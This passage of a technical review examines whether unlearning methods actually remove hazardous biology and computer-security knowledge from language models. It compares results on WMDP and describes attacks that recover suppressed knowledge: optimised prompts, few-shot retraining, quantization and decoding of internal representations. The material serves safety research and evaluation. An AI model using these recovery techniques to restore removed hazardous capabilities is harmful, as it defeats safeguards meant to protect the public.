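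Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs towards right angles to the original outputs, much as Circuit Breakers does with representations. The table gives results on biology questions from Deeb and Roger's version of WMDP, using their split between retraining and test questions. The original model scored 64.0 per cent on these questions and 65.1 per cent on MMLU.

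| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU and MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

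The last combination is among the best evidence for removal so far. Accuracy stayed close to guessing after retraining on related questions, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability. Most of the improvement came from CIR, though. MCU without CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by only about one point. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered it by another 3.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of about seven points for a test on 157 questions, the size Deeb and Roger used. The drop was larger on computer security, from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent.

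MCU's results also depend on its settings. When Xiao and colleagues removed only two dominant directions instead of eight, accuracy on biology after retraining rose to 36.7 per cent, worse than without MCU. A developer would have to run the retraining test to find a good setting, and then need a different test to check the final model.

### Lower numerical precision

Developers often quantize a model before running it, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory and computing time. With 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 levels. Quantization uses no training text, so it can't teach the model any biology. If forgotten answers return afterwards, the model must still have contained them.

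*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reported that up to 83 per cent of forgotten knowledge returned after quantization, according to Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) in *Forgetting That Sticks*. Sadhu and colleagues explain that unlearning spreads its changes over billions of weights, and that each change is between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between two quantization levels. Most weights therefore round to the same level as before unlearning.

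This explanation is incomplete. If a change is 400 times smaller than the gap, about one weight in 400 will still cross a rounding boundary. That weight then moves by a whole gap, which is 400 times as far as training moved it. Over billions of weights, the average change stays roughly the same but becomes much noisier. Quantization should therefore weaken unlearning in some cases and hardly affect it in others.

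Sadhu and colleagues got similar results when they quantised unlearned models to 4 bits. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on hazardous biology was 26.0 per cent at full precision and 31.0 per cent at 4 bits. The original model had scored 76.3 per cent, so quantisation restored only a tenth of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent had also ruined the model's general ability, lowering its MMLU score from 60.3 to 23.5 per cent. With NPO, accuracy fell by two points at 4 bits. The largest rise was for SimNPO on Qwen-3-8B, where accuracy on computer security went from 27.0 to 40.3 per cent, recovering half of what unlearning had removed. The paper's text reports a rise of six to seven points for every gradient-based method, but its table contradicts this.

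The comparison also has no 4-bit score for the original models. Rounding can raise or lower any model's score by a few points, so small changes are hard to interpret.

Sadhu and colleagues propose MANSU, which confines unlearning to the roughly 3 per cent of parameters most closely tied to the hazardous answers, then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. On Llama, biology accuracy was 43.0 per cent after unlearning and 39.0 per cent after quantization to 4 bits, and MMLU stayed within three points of the original. The unlearning survived quantization, but accuracy was still well above guessing, so the model had kept much of the knowledge.

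### Reading the representations

Researchers can also look for forgotten knowledge without changing the model. Łucki and colleagues converted the representations at each layer directly into probabilities for the letters A to D. After DPO, answers decoded from the best layer were right for 48.2 per cent of biology questions, compared with 27.9 per cent for the model's actual answers. The model was clearly still computing information about the right answers that did not reach its output.

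For RMU, the same reading gave only 31.8 per cent, but training on ten harmless examples restored the model to 61.6 per cent. RMU disrupts representations from an early layer onward, so the answers never form in later layers, even though the weights that would compute them are still there. A failed reading is therefore only weak evidence of removal, although a successful one is good evidence of suppression.

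Sadhu and colleagues measure internal change more directly. They estimate how much each connection $e$ in part of the original model contributed to the hazardous answers, with a score $s_e$, and repeat the estimate after unlearning. Their measure, circuit attribution divergence, is

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_e |s_e(\theta)|}$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. A value near zero means that the connections contribute as before, so any change in the answers must come from elsewhere. They read a value near 1 as a sign that the connections have stopped working. But the formula gives 1 if every score falls to zero and also if every score doubles, so a high value shows only that something changed. SimNPO scored 1.43 on Llama, higher than MANSU's 1.14, after it had cut the model's MMLU score by half.

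### Stress tests with prompts

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, 2026) varied the prompts without changing the weights. They placed related text or worked examples before the WMDP questions, tried several known attacks, and recorded the highest accuracy any of these reached. They also wrote 100 harmless expert questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones in each field. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B.

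| Method | Direct questions | Highest accuracy under attack | Harmless nearby questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | not tested | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 53.8% |

RMU and SimNPO looked almost equally good on direct questions, but under attack the SimNPO model's accuracy more than doubled while the RMU model's barely changed. However, the RMU model got only 26 per cent of the harmless questions on nearby topics right, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost a third of its MMLU score. It seems to have lost the ability to use biological knowledge in general. GPT-5.2 generated the nearby questions, and a human expert checked only those on computer security, but errors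 in the questions can't explain the drop, because the model answered them all correctly before unlearning.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU did less damage. The model scored 47 per cent on the nearby questions and lost almost nothing on MMLU. The attacks raised its accuracy on hazardous biology only from 31.7 to 36.4 per cent. Łucki and colleagues had used an optimised prompt to reach 53.9 per cent on an RMU version of the same model, and Diamant and colleagues included that type of attack in their tests. The 36.4 per cent is therefore the best result of one set of attempts, and another attacker could exceed it.

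### Whether the tests teach the model

Any test that trains a model may give it the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen even when the training and test questions seem unrelated. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before the TOFU benchmark and so couldn't have learned about the benchmark's invented authors. After they trained it on up to 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, it did significantly better on other questions about those authors. It had no forgotten knowledge to recover, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions or the answers. If it had been an unlearned model, a researcher might have reported the improvement as failed unlearning.

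Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to optimised prompts, which is that the prompt itself could contain the answers. Writing down the answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes some 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prompt that Łucki and colleagues used was therefore long enough to contain the answers, but it very probably didn't, because they had optimised it on only six questions and the answers to the rest played no part in producing it.

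How much knowledge appears to return after unlearning can depend on the form of the answer. With the optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9 per cent when the test compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3 per cent when the model had to write its answer. Someone who wanted instructions from the model would have gained little from the recovered knowledge. Similarly, after further training, the NPO model's accuracy returned when the test compared letters but not when it compared the full text of the options.

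The tests can also miss suppressed knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that forgotten material usually took fewer examples to bring back when the retraining text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. If a tester chooses a different format, the unlearning may look more permanent than it is. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test could add, and test the model in the forms in which people will use it.

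This criticism weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. It does little to weaken Łucki and colleagues' results with ten harmless examples, which are too few to teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions. Practice with the format can't explain the recovery either, because the RMU model could still answer MMLU questions in the same format. Feng and colleagues attribute the recovery to 62.4 per cent to five examples from the retain set, but those examples came from the forget set. Examples from the retain set gave almost the same result. The criticism doesn't apply to the evidence from quantizing models or deleting weights, since neither involves training on text.

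Li and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set. After gradient ascent and retraining, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.6 per cent on computer security. Diamant and colleagues measured only 44.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B before any unlearning. The two studies may have used slightly different models and settings, but a model can't recover more than it had, so it probably learned some of what it needed to score 59.6 per cent during retraining.

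### A control for first learning

To separate relearning from first learning, a researcher needs a model that never learned the material. Give the same further training to that model, the unlearned model and the original, and call their accuracies afterwards $N$, $U$ and $O$. The share of the knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed is then roughly

$$\frac{U - N}{O - N}$$

Suppose the original model scores 65 per cent and the unlearned model 58 per cent. If the model that never learned the material scores 30 per cent, the unlearned model's lead over it is 28 points, which is 80 per cent of the original's 35-point lead. If that model scores 50 per cent after the same training, the leads are 8 and 15 points, and the share is about 53 per cent.

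Deeb and Roger (2024) require that training on $T$ not improve accuracy on $V$ in a model that has learned neither. They checked this for the invented birthdays, which is easy because the facts are new to every model. For knowledge from pre-training, the check would need a second model pre-trained without the material. Invented facts are only a partial substitute, since models seem to forget them more thoroughly than facts learned in pre-training.

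The control is even harder to build for harmful replies, because a model pre-trained on internet text already gives them. The best available comparison is often the original model after the same further training. Li and colleagues included this comparison in their tests of refusals.

### Filtering the pre-training data

A developer could also avoid the problem by keeping the material out of pre-training. In 2024, Deeb and Roger called this impractical because the datasets are so large, and Łucki and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to discard all the harmful text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did it for one subject, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological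 threats, and the filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities.

Teaching a filtered model the hazardous subject takes far more training than the ten examples that reversed RMU. This is expected, because a model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge to recover and has to learn it from the beginning. However, filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and a developer has to decide what to filter before paying for pre-training.

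Filtering is also better suited to removing a subject than a behaviour. A classifier can find most pages about dangerous pathogens, but harmful replies draw on ordinary knowledge and on the model's general tendency to continue a text in the way it began.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to turn suppression into something closer to removal in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs contain little trace of it. A student that starts from random weights learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't acquire any knowledge that the teacher retains but suppresses.

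Training an existing model to match another's outputs isn't enough to remove a harmful behaviour. In one experiment, researchers took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never learned it, which is about as good a target as unlearning could have. A little further training still brought the ability back. So two models can behave almost identically, including on every test of harmful replies, yet differ greatly in how easily the behaviour returns.

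Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also developed a version that takes less. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which damages the weights without erasing everything useful, and then trains that copy on the unlearned model's outputs. More noise makes the result more robust but requires more training to repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. This helps a developer who would otherwise retrain, but it is still far more computation than WPN and Safe Unlearning need, which are attractive because they use only a few hundred training examples.
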